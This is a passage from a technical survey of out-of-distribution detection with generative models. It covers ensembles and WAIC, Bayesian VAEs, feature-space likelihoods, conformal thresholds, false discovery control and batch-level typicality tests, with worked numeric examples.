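This could explain a result like the typicality paper's, but it fits the results of Morningstar and colleagues less well. If they had used bits per dimension, WAIC would have ranked images almost exactly as the mean log-likelihood does, and its AUROC would probably not have fallen from 0.990 to 0.802 for the model trained on SVHN. When trained on CIFAR-10, their five models may have given SVHN images more similar likelihoods. The penalty they put on large weights to prevent memorisation could have made the models more alike, but no experiment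 has isolated this effect.

The disagreement needed also depends on how much the models disagree on in-distribution data. If their standard deviation is 100 nats on CIFAR-10 images, it must be about 111 nats on SVHN for the difference in variance to reach 2,280. A small change in how much the models vary could therefore determine whether WAIC works.

Five models also give a noisy estimate of the variance. If the log-likelihoods are normally distributed across models, the sample variance of five values is less than half the true variance about 26% of the time. With 20 models, this happens about 4% of the time.

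Treating the ensemble's mean and variance as separate statistics is safer. We can convert each to a p-value on held-out data, or give both to a one-class detector that standardises its inputs. The unit then does not affect the result, because changing it does not change how inputs rank on either statistic. The method still assumes that outliers cause an unusual amount of disagreement.

### Bayesian VAEs

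A Bayesian VAE collects many plausible sets of weights from one training run instead of training every model separately. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato use stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which adds noise to the training updates so that the weights keep moving among settings that explain the data well. They discard the first epoch and save the weights after each later one.

One version trains a single encoder in the ordinary way and samples only the decoder's weights. The other samples the weights of both the encoder and the decoder, because a single encoder can assign outliers the wrong codes with high confidence.

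For detection, they measure how unevenly the M models explain an input. If model m gives the input a likelihood p_m(x), the disagreement statistic is

D(x) = 1 / Σ wₘ², where wₘ = p_m(x) / Σ p_j(x).

The weight wₘ is the probability that model m generated the input, if one of the M models did and all were equally likely beforehand. D equals M when every model gives the input the same likelihood, and approaches 1 when one model's likelihood is far higher than the rest. A low D suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. Such an input would also change our beliefs about which model is right, so the lower D is, the more we could learn about the parameters from the input.

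With five models, equal likelihoods give D = 5. If the log-likelihoods are 1 nat apart (−100, −101, −102, −103 and −104), D is about 2.1, and if they are 10 nats apart, D is about 1.0001. D therefore falls sharply with small disagreements but barely changes once they are large. Software should compute D from the differences between log-likelihoods, because the likelihoods are often too small for a computer to represent.

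Unlike WAIC, D does not have to offset the high likelihoods of simple images, because adding the same amount to all five log-likelihoods leaves it unchanged. Changing how the images are represented has no effect on D either, because it adds the same term to every model's log-likelihood.

The table below gives AUROCs for the two versions and other methods, all using VAEs. For the last row, the models were trained on eight of the ten FashionMNIST classes and tested on the other two, and the results were averaged over five choices of classes.

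| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | Background ratio | WAIC | Bayesian, one encoder | Bayesian, sampled encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.482 | 0.617 | 0.541 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.395 | 0.570 | 0.293 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| FashionMNIST, eight classes | Other two classes | 0.565 | 0.482 | 0.560 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

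The Bayesian VAEs beat every other method on all three benchmarks. Sampling the encoder worked slightly better than using a single encoder when the outliers came from another dataset, but slightly worse when they were unfamiliar types of clothing.

But the competing methods were unusually weak in this experiment. The plain likelihood reached only 0.574 on CIFAR-10 images under a VAE trained on SVHN, whereas Li and colleagues reported 0.999 on the same pair with a different VAE. A single well-suited model can do much better than the Bayesian VAE's 0.814. Most other papers report a failure on the reverse pair. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found that their VAE's likelihoods worked reasonably well on it, but they did not include it in the comparison.

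The comparison also changes both how the models are obtained and which detection score is used, so it is unclear how much of the Bayesian VAEs' gain would remain if one computed D from five independently trained VAEs.

They also used D to check latent codes, which matters when a program searches a VAE's latent space for new designs such as molecules. They decoded each code into several images and averaged D over them. This worked better than two other methods. But nobody knows which latent codes are out-of-distribution, so they labeled the codes by how much five image classifiers disagreed. The test therefore shows that the members of two kinds of ensemble tend to disagree on similar codes, which is weaker evidence than detecting known outliers would be.

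Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, compare this sampler with two other ways of obtaining several decoders:

- Bayes by Backpropagation learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, then draws random weights from those distributions.
- Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through, then draws new weights from it.

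They tested the resulting ensembles with the average likelihood, typicality, D and WAIC, and report that two simple detection scores of their own did better than all of these.

Their formula for WAIC uses the likelihood p(x) where Choi and colleagues use log p(x). This may be only a slip in notation, but implementing the formula as written would change the method completely. For an image with a log-likelihood of −1,000, p(x) is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The mean and variance would be zero for most images. Anyone comparing published WAIC results should check the formula in the code as well as the units.

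### Ensembles of GAN discriminators

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do not provide a likelihood, but high variance among the discriminators' outputs in an ensemble of GANs can suggest that an input is an outlier. In Choi and colleagues' two-dimensional example, no single discriminator's boundary enclosed the data, but the discriminators' outputs agreed near the data and varied elsewhere.

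For images, they trained each GAN for 20,000 generator updates, froze the generator, and trained the discriminator for another 4,000 steps so that it learned a clear boundary. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROCs were:

| Outliers | One discriminator | Variance across discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.683 | 0.623 |
| CelebA | 0.572 | 0.744 |
| ImageNet | 0.491 | 0.626 |
| Upside down | 0.592 | 0.528 |

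The ensemble helped on CelebA and ImageNet but did worse on SVHN and upside-down photographs. The gains were larger when the training data was MNIST, with AUROC rising from 0.527 to 0.812 on Omniglot and from 0.008 to 1.000 on Gaussian noise. The FashionMNIST figures match those published for a VAE's rate on all eight sources of outliers. This suggests a copying error, so the figures are not reliable evidence.

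### Errors that every model shares

Comparing models trained from different random starting weights only exposes mistakes that vary from one training run to the next. If the architecture or the training data causes a mistake, all the models are likely to make it.

The analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues of flows with a constant volume term predicts that SVHN gets a higher average log-likelihood than CIFAR-10 whatever the model's weights, so retraining from other starting weights cannot reverse the order. Averaging the log-likelihoods of an ensemble of these flows therefore still scores SVHN higher on average.

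WAIC could still work under this analysis, because the size of SVHN's lead depends on the weights and can vary between models. When likelihoods are measured in nats, a spread of about 2% of the lead can be enough, as the units calculation showed. A histogram of averaged likelihoods, like the one Nalisnick and colleagues published for their five Glow models, could easily hide variation this small. The derivation also does not cover the ordinary Glow models that Choi and colleagues used.

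Upside-down photographs are harder to detect because they have the same colours, contrast and local texture as upright ones, and likelihood models rely heavily on such features. All five models can therefore give them likelihoods similar to those of upright photographs, with little variation between models, which is consistent with WAIC's AUROC of 0.504.

More varied models should share fewer mistakes. EncMin2L, for example, merges diffusion models that receive different descriptions of the same image. When the architectures differ, their log-likelihoods may not be directly comparable. If one model's log-likelihood is 500 nats higher than the others' for every image, the variance across models will be large even for ordinary photographs. Subtracting each model's average log-likelihood on held-out data removes this constant difference, and converting each model's log-likelihoods to p-values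 also puts them on the same scale.

### What an ensemble costs

Training five independent models takes five times as much computation as training one, although separate machines can train them at the same time. Choi and colleagues trained each Glow for 200,000 steps on a single GPU, so the ensemble took a million steps. They also trained the VAEs separately, and scoring one image with 16 codes per model takes 80 decoder passes.

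A Bayesian VAE needs only one training run but still evaluates each image repeatedly. With five saved decoders and 16 codes for each, it needs 80 decoder passes per image, the same as an ensemble of five VAEs. Sharing one encoder saves four encoder passes and the memory for four encoders.

Using several models does not always improve detection. In the credit card fraud test, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.946 for one VAE. Morningstar and colleagues found that DoSE outperformed the competing methods on the difficult pairs whether it used one model or all five. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DoSE with one Glow model scored 0.973, while WAIC with five scored 0.143. An ensemble is easier to justify when several trained copies already exist, for example because a developer needs them to measure how much results vary between training runs.

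## Changing the data or the model instead of the statistic

Most of the combinations so far compensate for the faults of a likelihood computed on raw pixels. A single likelihood computed on something else might be enough, which is worth checking before building a combination. A generative model can instead learn the density of a pretrained encoder's features, which reflect an image's content more than individual pixels do.

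In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. A flow trained on the features of CelebA faces gave SVHN house numbers low likelihoods, unlike flows trained on the faces' pixels. The AUROCs were close to 1 for flows trained on CelebA or SVHN features. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, which have 3,072 pixel values, so the smaller size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

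In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) fitted flows to the features of pretrained classifiers and reported state-of-the-art detection. More recent work replaces the flow with a diffusion model.

### From an image to a feature likelihood

The procedure is:

1. Pass the training images through the encoder and save the features from a late layer.
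2. Standardise each feature to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Train a diffusion model on the features.
4. For a new image, compute the features and their log-likelihood under the diffusion model.
5. Flag the image if the log-likelihood is below a threshold chosen on held-out data.

A diffusion model's training objective gives only a bound on the likelihood. To get the likelihood itself, we can replace the random noising process with a deterministic one that has the same distribution at every noise level. If the random process is dz = f(z, t) dt + g(t) dw, where w is random noise, the deterministic version is the probability-flow equation:

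dz/dt = v(z, t) = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(z).

The diffusion model supplies the last gradient, because its prediction of the noise in z is proportional to it. Solving the equation carries a feature vector z(0) to a point z(T) in a nearly standard Gaussian, and

log p₀(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·v dt.

The two terms are the latent density and the volume term of a normalizing flow, with many small steps instead of a fixed number of layers.

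Suppose there is a single feature, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 before standardising. The equation maps this distribution to the standard Gaussian by halving every value. A value of 6 becomes 3, where the log-density is −5.42. Halving all distances adds log ½ = −0.69, so the log-likelihood is −6.11, which equals the log-density of the original distribution at 6.

The divergence ∇·v is the sum of the diagonal of J, a matrix of derivatives that is large when there are many features. Hutchinson's estimator avoids computing the whole matrix by drawing a random vector ε and computing εᵀJε, which equals the sum on average. Järve and colleagues solve the equation in 50 steps, evaluating the network four times per step, so each image takes about 200 evaluations.

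### Detection with feature likelihoods

Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that the fault lies in image space and not in likelihood, and model representations instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues tested the same idea on OpenOOD, a benchmark that gives competing detectors the same encoders and data. Their encoders are ResNet-18 classifiers of the in-distribution classes. They compared three detection scores:

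- the full log-likelihood;
- the latent density alone, log p_T(z(T)), which doesn't require the divergence;
- a class-based measure, which adds heavy noise to the features and compares how well the diffusion model predicts that noise when told each of the classifier's five most likely classes.

The table gives average AUROCs for near-OOD and far-OOD sources. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet. The last two rows use the same features without a diffusion model.

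| Detection score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Latent density | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Class-based measure | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
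| Gaussian, independent features | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |

On CIFAR-10, computing the density in latent space clearly helps. It scored 0.939 on SVHN and 0.885 on CIFAR-100, where likelihood statistics computed on pixels usually stay below 0.65.

On ImageNet-200, the full likelihood detects near-OOD images at close to chance level, and a simple Gaussian does better. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small to capture 200 classes. If so, moving to features doesn't remove the need for a good density estimate. The CIFAR-100 model also gave its test images a different range of likelihoods from its training images, which they suspect was due to overfitting.

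Nearest neighbours beat all three diffusion-based detection scores in every column, which weakens the case for spending over three hours of GPU time on the CIFAR-10 diffusion model. The experiment still supports the narrower claim that likelihood can work in a suitable space.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Another approach keeps the pixel model but alters the image before computing its likelihood. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity published by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem in 2022. If P is the in-distribution source, Q the outlier source and P_θ the model, the average log-likelihood of in-distribution data exceeds that of outliers by

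KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy. Suppose the model's divergence is 100 nats from photographs and 1,000 from house numbers, but photographs have 3,000 nats more entropy. The difference is 1,000 − 100 − 3,000 = −2,100, so house numbers get the higher average log-likelihood even though the model fits them much worse. This restates the effect of image complexity in terms of entropy.

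Adding independent noise to the outliers raises H(Q). When Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise only to SVHN images, the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 Glow approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. A real detector doesn't know which images are outliers, so their method, SPEM, adds more noise to less familiar images:

1. Store features of the training images from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, capping unusually large values.
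2. Find λ, the highest cosine similarity between the new image's features and any stored features.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) to the pixels.
4. Use the flow's log-likelihood for the noisy image as the detection score.

An image with λ = 0.95 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, while one with λ = 0.70 gets 0.12. The flow does not need retraining.

They tested ten pairs of datasets with ResFlow, another normalizing flow. These are the AUROCs for six of them:

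| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | λ alone | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
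| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM corrects the reversal in both directions, but λ alone does at least as well on nine of the ten pairs. In the "noise only" version, the flow receives pure noise at a level set by λ, without the image. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy governs a flow's likelihood more than image content does. But λ is the only information about the image that reaches the flow in this version, so the flow's likelihood cannot add anything to λ for detection.

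They tried to show that the flow can contribute when similarity is less reliable. They drew λ at random so that it had an AUROC of about 0.76 by itself, and SPEM raised this to between 0.785 and 0.819. However, the flows were trained on SVHN, and their plain likelihood already had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the same three sources of outliers, so adding noise controlled by a poor similarity measure made a nearly perfect detector much worse.

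SPEM's result also depends on the encoder. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, it scored 0.964 with ResNet-50, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152. If a good encoder is available, it is simpler to use its similarity directly. The flow's likelihood, not degraded by noise, can then serve as a second statistic with its own p-value.

### Following one part of a flow

An input may be anomalous only in a small part, such as one mispronounced sound in a sentence. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines that part separately. A continuous normalizing flow moves noise to data along paths given by a learned velocity, much as the probability-flow equation does, and it can also run backwards from data to noise.

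To compute the likelihood of one segment, the method follows the whole utterance but sets the velocity outside the segment to zero in the likelihood calculation. Otherwise, changes in the rest of the utterance would affect the segment's estimated density. The network still receives the surrounding speech as context.

They also measure how straight the segment's path is, because they train with flow matching, which encourages straight paths. One measure divides the distance between the endpoints by the length of the path. A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 north has length 7 but ends 5 units from its start, so its ratio is 0.71, compared with 1 for a straight path. The other averages the cosine of the angle between the movement so far and the overall movement.

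The test used F5-TTS, a text-to-speech model trained on about 100,000 hours of speech, and 5,180 recordings of children aged 6 to 11. For each sound, Cao and colleagues masked the segment in the model's context and ran the flow backwards, guided by the correct text. They then repeated the run without the text and compared the two results. This comparison removes some effects of the speaker and the recording, much as a background model does in a likelihood ratio.

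| Measure | AUROC, one run | AUROC, relative to a run without text |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| Latent density | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| Distance from the Gaussian shell | 0.578 | 0.391 |
| Endpoint distance / path length | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| Average cosine | 0.516 | 0.738 |

The path measures beat the likelihood only in the relative version, and in a single run they were barely better than guessing. The best of them slightly outperformed an older method based on speech recognition (0.723), but a newer one reached 0.915. Cao and colleagues tested no images and no other speech task, so path straightness is a candidate statistic for continuous flows rather than a replacement for tests that already work.

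### What the encoder has already seen

An encoder's broad pretraining data may include the kinds of object that a test treats as outliers. ImageNet, for example, contains many of the kinds of object in CIFAR-100. A feature-based detector for CIFAR-10 can use distinctions that the encoder learned from those objects, while a Glow trained from scratch learns only from CIFAR-10. A high AUROC is then weak evidence that the detector will catch outliers unlike anything in the pretraining data.

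Järve and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their encoders used no outlier data, yet the detector's AUROC on SVHN was above 0.93, so broad pretraining is not necessary to correct the best-known reversal. However, the encoders learned from class labels, which the pixel models in earlier comparisons didn't have.

Kim and Yoon concede that SPEM has a pretrained encoder and its likelihood-based competitors do not. They treat the plain likelihood of the same flow as the controlled comparison. This shows that the noise changes the flow's ranking, but comparing SPEM with λ alone is a fairer test of it as a detector.

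The encoder's prior exposure is acceptable in a deployed system, which can use the same encoder. It becomes a problem when someone credits the density model with the encoder's contribution. Comparing detectors on identical features avoids this error, and such comparisons give much weaker evidence for feature likelihoods than the gap between 0.08 on pixels and 0.94 on features suggests.

### What the encoder leaves out

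An encoder can also discard the information needed to detect a shift. If it maps an ordinary image and an outlier to the same features, no detector that receives only those features can separate them. The best possible detector on features therefore cannot outperform the best possible detector on pixels. Features help because their density is easier to use, even though they contain less information.

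Kim and Yoon tested λ on altered MNIST digits. It detected fog very well (AUROC above 0.999) but did poorly on rotation (0.620), shearing (0.698) and shifts in position (0.707). SPEM scored almost the same. Kim and Yoon point out that these geometric changes barely affect entropy, so the noise cannot help much. λ's low scores suggest that the encoder's features also change little. EncMin2L's failures, such as DINOv2's poor detection of corrupted photographs, are another form of the same problem.

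A practitioner can look for some of these gaps without real outliers by rotating, blurring or otherwise altering held-out images and checking how the features change. If an alteration matters in the application but doesn't change the detection score, the practitioner needs another encoder or a pixel-based statistic.

### When features can replace a combination

A single detector on features is a sensible first choice when a suitable encoder exists and the expected outliers are unfamiliar kinds of object. Nearest neighbours should be tried first. A feature likelihood is worth the extra work only if it outperforms nearest neighbours on the same features, or if the application needs a density for another reason.

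If the outliers might also include faults that the encoder ignores, the feature likelihood works better combined with another statistic. For example, a camera system could convert the feature likelihood and a pixel-based typicality statistic to p-values, then merge them with Tippett's method. The feature likelihood would mainly respond to unfamiliar objects, and the typicality statistic to changes in the sensor. Features from a second encoder are another option, as in EncMin2L.

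Many kinds of data have no good pretrained encoder. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) takes two statistics from a diffusion model trained only on unlabelled in-distribution images. The first is reconstruction error, the squared difference between an image and the model's reconstruction of it from a noisy copy.

Reconstruction error can fail for much the same reason as likelihood. Suppose even ideal denoisers leave an average error of 10 on photographs and 4 on house numbers, because house numbers are simpler. Using the photograph denoiser on house numbers might add 3, for a total of 7, so the outliers would still have the lower error.

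The second statistic measures how strongly a layer inside the generative model itself responds to small random changes in the noisy image. DUO uses the layer that best separates held-out images from their rotated and flipped copies. It then standardises both statistics on held-out data and takes a weighted average. Javid and colleagues report that DUO's average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets is about 6 percentage points higher than the strongest competitor's, and that DUO runs at more than 30 times that competitor's speed.

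## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A detection score such as DUO's weighted average ranks inputs from least to most suspicious. Deciding which to flag also requires a cutoff, and even a good ranking gives poor decisions if the cutoff is wrong or outliers are rare.

### Calibrating the final detection score

The most reliable way to set the cutoff is to rank the finished detector's output against fresh held-out data, which also allows for dependence between the tests. With 10,000 in-distribution inputs that the generative model has never seen, one could use:

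1. 4,000 to fit the detector, including its density estimates, weights or reference values for p-values;
2. 3,000 as a calibration set, to choose the cutoff;
3. 3,000 to check the false alarm rate at that cutoff.

Fisher's method, for example, combines the p-values 0.04 and 0.10 into 0.026 if the tests are independent. If 41 of 999 calibration inputs have a combined p-value of 0.026 or lower, the recalibrated p-value is (1 + 41)/1,000 = 0.042. With a target false alarm rate of 3%, the detector would flag this input before recalibration but not after.

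A small calibration set makes the cutoff imprecise. With 999 inputs and a target of 5%, the true false alarm rate varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. With 99 inputs and the same target, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. With 999 inputs and a target of 1%, it is 0.3 points, nearly a third of the target.

The inputs in the third group should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 inputs and ten equal bins, each bin should hold 100, give or take about 10. Too many low p-values suggest that the detector has learned features of the data used to fit it. Bergamin and colleagues ran this check for a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST and found that the p-values for both typicality and the score statistic were close to uniform on test images.

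The lowest p-values need to be counted separately because they determine the false alarm rate. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard check for uniformity, measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares. With 1,000 inputs and a much larger calibration set, it detects only gaps above about 0.043. If 3% of inputs had p-values below 0.01 instead of the expected 1%, the gap there would be 0.02, so a detector with three times the intended false alarms could pass the test.

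### Conformal p-values and drift

Statisticians call these rank-based p-values conformal. They guarantee an average false alarm rate no higher than the target if the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The guarantee holds even if the generative model is poor and the statistics are dependent, as long as nobody uses the calibration set to fit or choose the detector.

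The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that gave every input a random number would satisfy it without being able to tell out-of-distribution inputs from ordinary ones. It also covers only the average false alarm rate, which can be much higher for some kinds of ordinary input. Suppose 90% of ordinary photographs are taken in the daytime and have a false alarm rate of 3%, while the other 10% are taken at night and have a rate of 23%. The overall rate is still the guaranteed 5%.

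Drift means that calibration data and new inputs are no longer exchangeable. If a new camera raises the detection scores of ordinary photographs by half a standard deviation, and the scores are normally distributed, a cutoff set for a 5% false alarm rate gives 12.6%. Recalibrating on recent data solves this, but someone first has to check that the data are in-distribution. If 20 of 1,000 calibration inputs are extreme outliers, they take up 20 of the 50 places above a 5% cutoff. The false alarm rate then falls to about 3%, and the detector misses more outliers.

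A change in the share of flagged inputs is a useful warning. Among 10,000 in-distribution inputs, a 5% cutoff should flag about 500, with a standard deviation of 22. A rise to 1,260 could come from drift or from an increase in outliers, so someone has to inspect a sample of the flagged inputs to find the cause.

### When outliers are rare

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, and the detector catches 90% of outliers with a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

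This is a strong detector by the usual measure. If its detection scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups, those two rates imply an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC does not depend on how common outliers are, so it gives no warning of the problem. A stricter cutoff makes the flags more trustworthy but misses more outliers:

| False alarm rate | Outliers flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
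|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 10 | 81% |
| 0.037% | 33 | 4 | 90% |

Which row to use depends on how bad each kind of error is. If each flag sends an image to a person for a quick look, 585 flags may be acceptable, but they probably aren't if each flag shuts down a machine. Very strict cutoffs also need a lot of calibration data, because with 3,000 images, a cutoff for 0.037% depends on the single most extreme image.

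### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

When many inputs arrive together, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, can choose a cutoff that limits the share of wrong flags. For m inputs and a level q, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with kq/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this limit.
4. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

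Take ten inputs with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.045 and five values above 0.2. At level 0.1, the limits rise in steps of 0.01:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 6 | above 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The procedure flags five inputs. The Bonferroni correction, which uses the limit q/m for every input, flags two. Because the procedure uses the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, it would still flag five if the fourth p-value were 0.042, above the limit of 0.04 for k = 4.

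Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 10%. Benjamini-Hochberg allows some false alarms but keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are wrong, below 10%. This holds when the p-values are independent or have the mild positive dependence that comes from ranking all the inputs against one calibration set.

The procedure often needs smaller p-values than a calibration set can provide. With 10,000 inputs and level 0.1, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.00001, but with 3,000 calibration images no p-value can be below 1/3,001, or about 0.00033. The procedure then flags nothing unless at least 34 inputs share that minimum. Converting Fisher's statistic with the chi-squared formula gives p-values down to about 0.000002, but these are accurate only if the tests are independent even in the extreme tails, and 3,000 images are too few to check this.

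### False discoveries and false alarms

The false discovery rate can be far higher than the false alarm rate. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the detector flags only 5% of ordinary inputs, but 85% of its flags are wrong.

Bergamin and colleagues do not clearly distinguish the false discovery rate from the false alarm rate. They describe the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure as guaranteeing that the rate of inliers classified as outliers stays below the chosen level, but that rate is the false alarm rate. In their experiment, they pooled the test images from both datasets, applied the procedure to the combined p-values, and plotted the share of inliers flagged and the share of outliers missed.

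For a model trained on FashionMNIST, the share of inliers flagged stayed below the level, and both kinds of error were low at small levels. They took this as evidence that the procedure worked, but it doesn't show that the false discovery rate was under control. If half the images were outliers, and the procedure flagged 8% of inliers and 60% of outliers at level 0.1, the share of inliers flagged would be below 10%, but 8/68, or about 12%, of the flags would be wrong.

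With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the procedure flagged only five images at every level below 0.2, and all five were in-distribution. So 100% of the flags were wrong, even though the false alarm rate was only 0.07% (five of the 7,000 CIFAR-10 test images that remained after 3,000 were set aside).

The cause is probably that their formula can produce p-values of zero, and an image with a p-value of zero is flagged at any significance level. For each statistic, about 7,000/3,001 = 2.3 ordinary images should be more extreme than the whole held-out set by chance, or 4.7 for two statistics. Adding 1 to the count would have prevented p-values of zero, though the detector might then have flagged nothing.

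### Judging several inputs together

In some applications, the detector can test a batch of inputs together instead of one at a time. If every input in the batch comes from the same source, averaging their log-likelihoods removes much of the random variation. Suppose the average log-likelihood of outliers is one standard deviation above that of normal inputs. A single outlier is hard to recognise, but the average of 25 inputs has a standard deviation one fifth as large, so the same gap becomes five standard deviations.

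Nalisnick and colleagues designed their typicality test for batches. For a batch of n inputs, it works as follows:

1. Compute a, the average log-likelihood of the training data.
2. Draw 50 batches of n inputs from the held-out set, with replacement. This resampling is called the bootstrap.
3. For each batch, compute the distance between its average log-likelihood and a.
4. Set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of these distances.
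5. Flag a new batch if its distance exceeds the cutoff.

The table gives the percentage of batches that the test flagged. Where the two sources match, the figures are false alarm rates.

| Model and training data | Source of the batch | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
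| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | ImageNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

With ten images per batch, the test detects every batch of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model. However, PixelCNN's false alarm rates are above the intended 1%. Fifty resampled batches are too few to estimate the 99th percentile, since a new batch exceeds the largest of 50 values about 2% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues report that using more resampled batches made little difference, so there may be another cause as well.

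Larger batches do not help when outliers have the same average log-likelihood as the training data. PixelCNN's log-likelihoods for NotMNIST letters overlap almost perfectly with those for clothing, and the test flagged 1% of the letter batches at every size. The test failed for the same reason with a Glow trained on CelebA, where the average for CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average for CelebA's test images was. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the test flagged about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even with 150 images in each. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have no classes in common. A more likely reason is that their images have similar colours and textures.

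Changing the test statistic can help when enlarging the batch does not. The maximum mean discrepancy test compares a batch with training data using the average gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. With PixelCNN and batches of ten, it flagged every NotMNIST batch but only 27% of the MNIST batches. The typicality test flagged all the MNIST batches. The two tests would therefore complement each other, but using both requires keeping training data available when the detector runs.

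Testing as few as two inputs together can clearly improve detection. For a PixelCNN++ with dropout trained on FashionMNIST, Bergamin and colleagues raised the AUROC of Fisher's method on MNIST from 0.937 to 0.993 by testing pairs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.683 to 0.780 for one PixelCNN++ and from 0.730 to 0.823 for the other. On CIFAR-100, it stayed below 0.63 for all five models.

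### Using batch normalization

Another approach makes the likelihood depend on the rest of the batch. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) uses models with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and variance. During training, the network does this using the mean and variance of the current batch. Afterwards, it normally uses a fixed mean and variance from the whole training set.

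Switching a trained model back to training mode barely changes the likelihoods of ordinary images but sharply lowers those of outliers. For a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 test images went from 3.48 to 3.51 bits per dimension, while images of house numbers went from 2.44 to 11.10.

Song and colleagues explain the effect with a small flow. The training data have one coordinate that is always close to −1 or 1, so its variance is 1. The outliers are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 1/12. With the fixed training values, the outliers stay near the centre of the latent Gaussian and have an average log-likelihood of −1.92, higher than the training data's −2.84. In training mode, the network stretches one of the outliers' latent coordinates by √12 ≈ 3.5, and their average falls to −2.38. The outliers still have the higher likelihood, but only theirs has changed.

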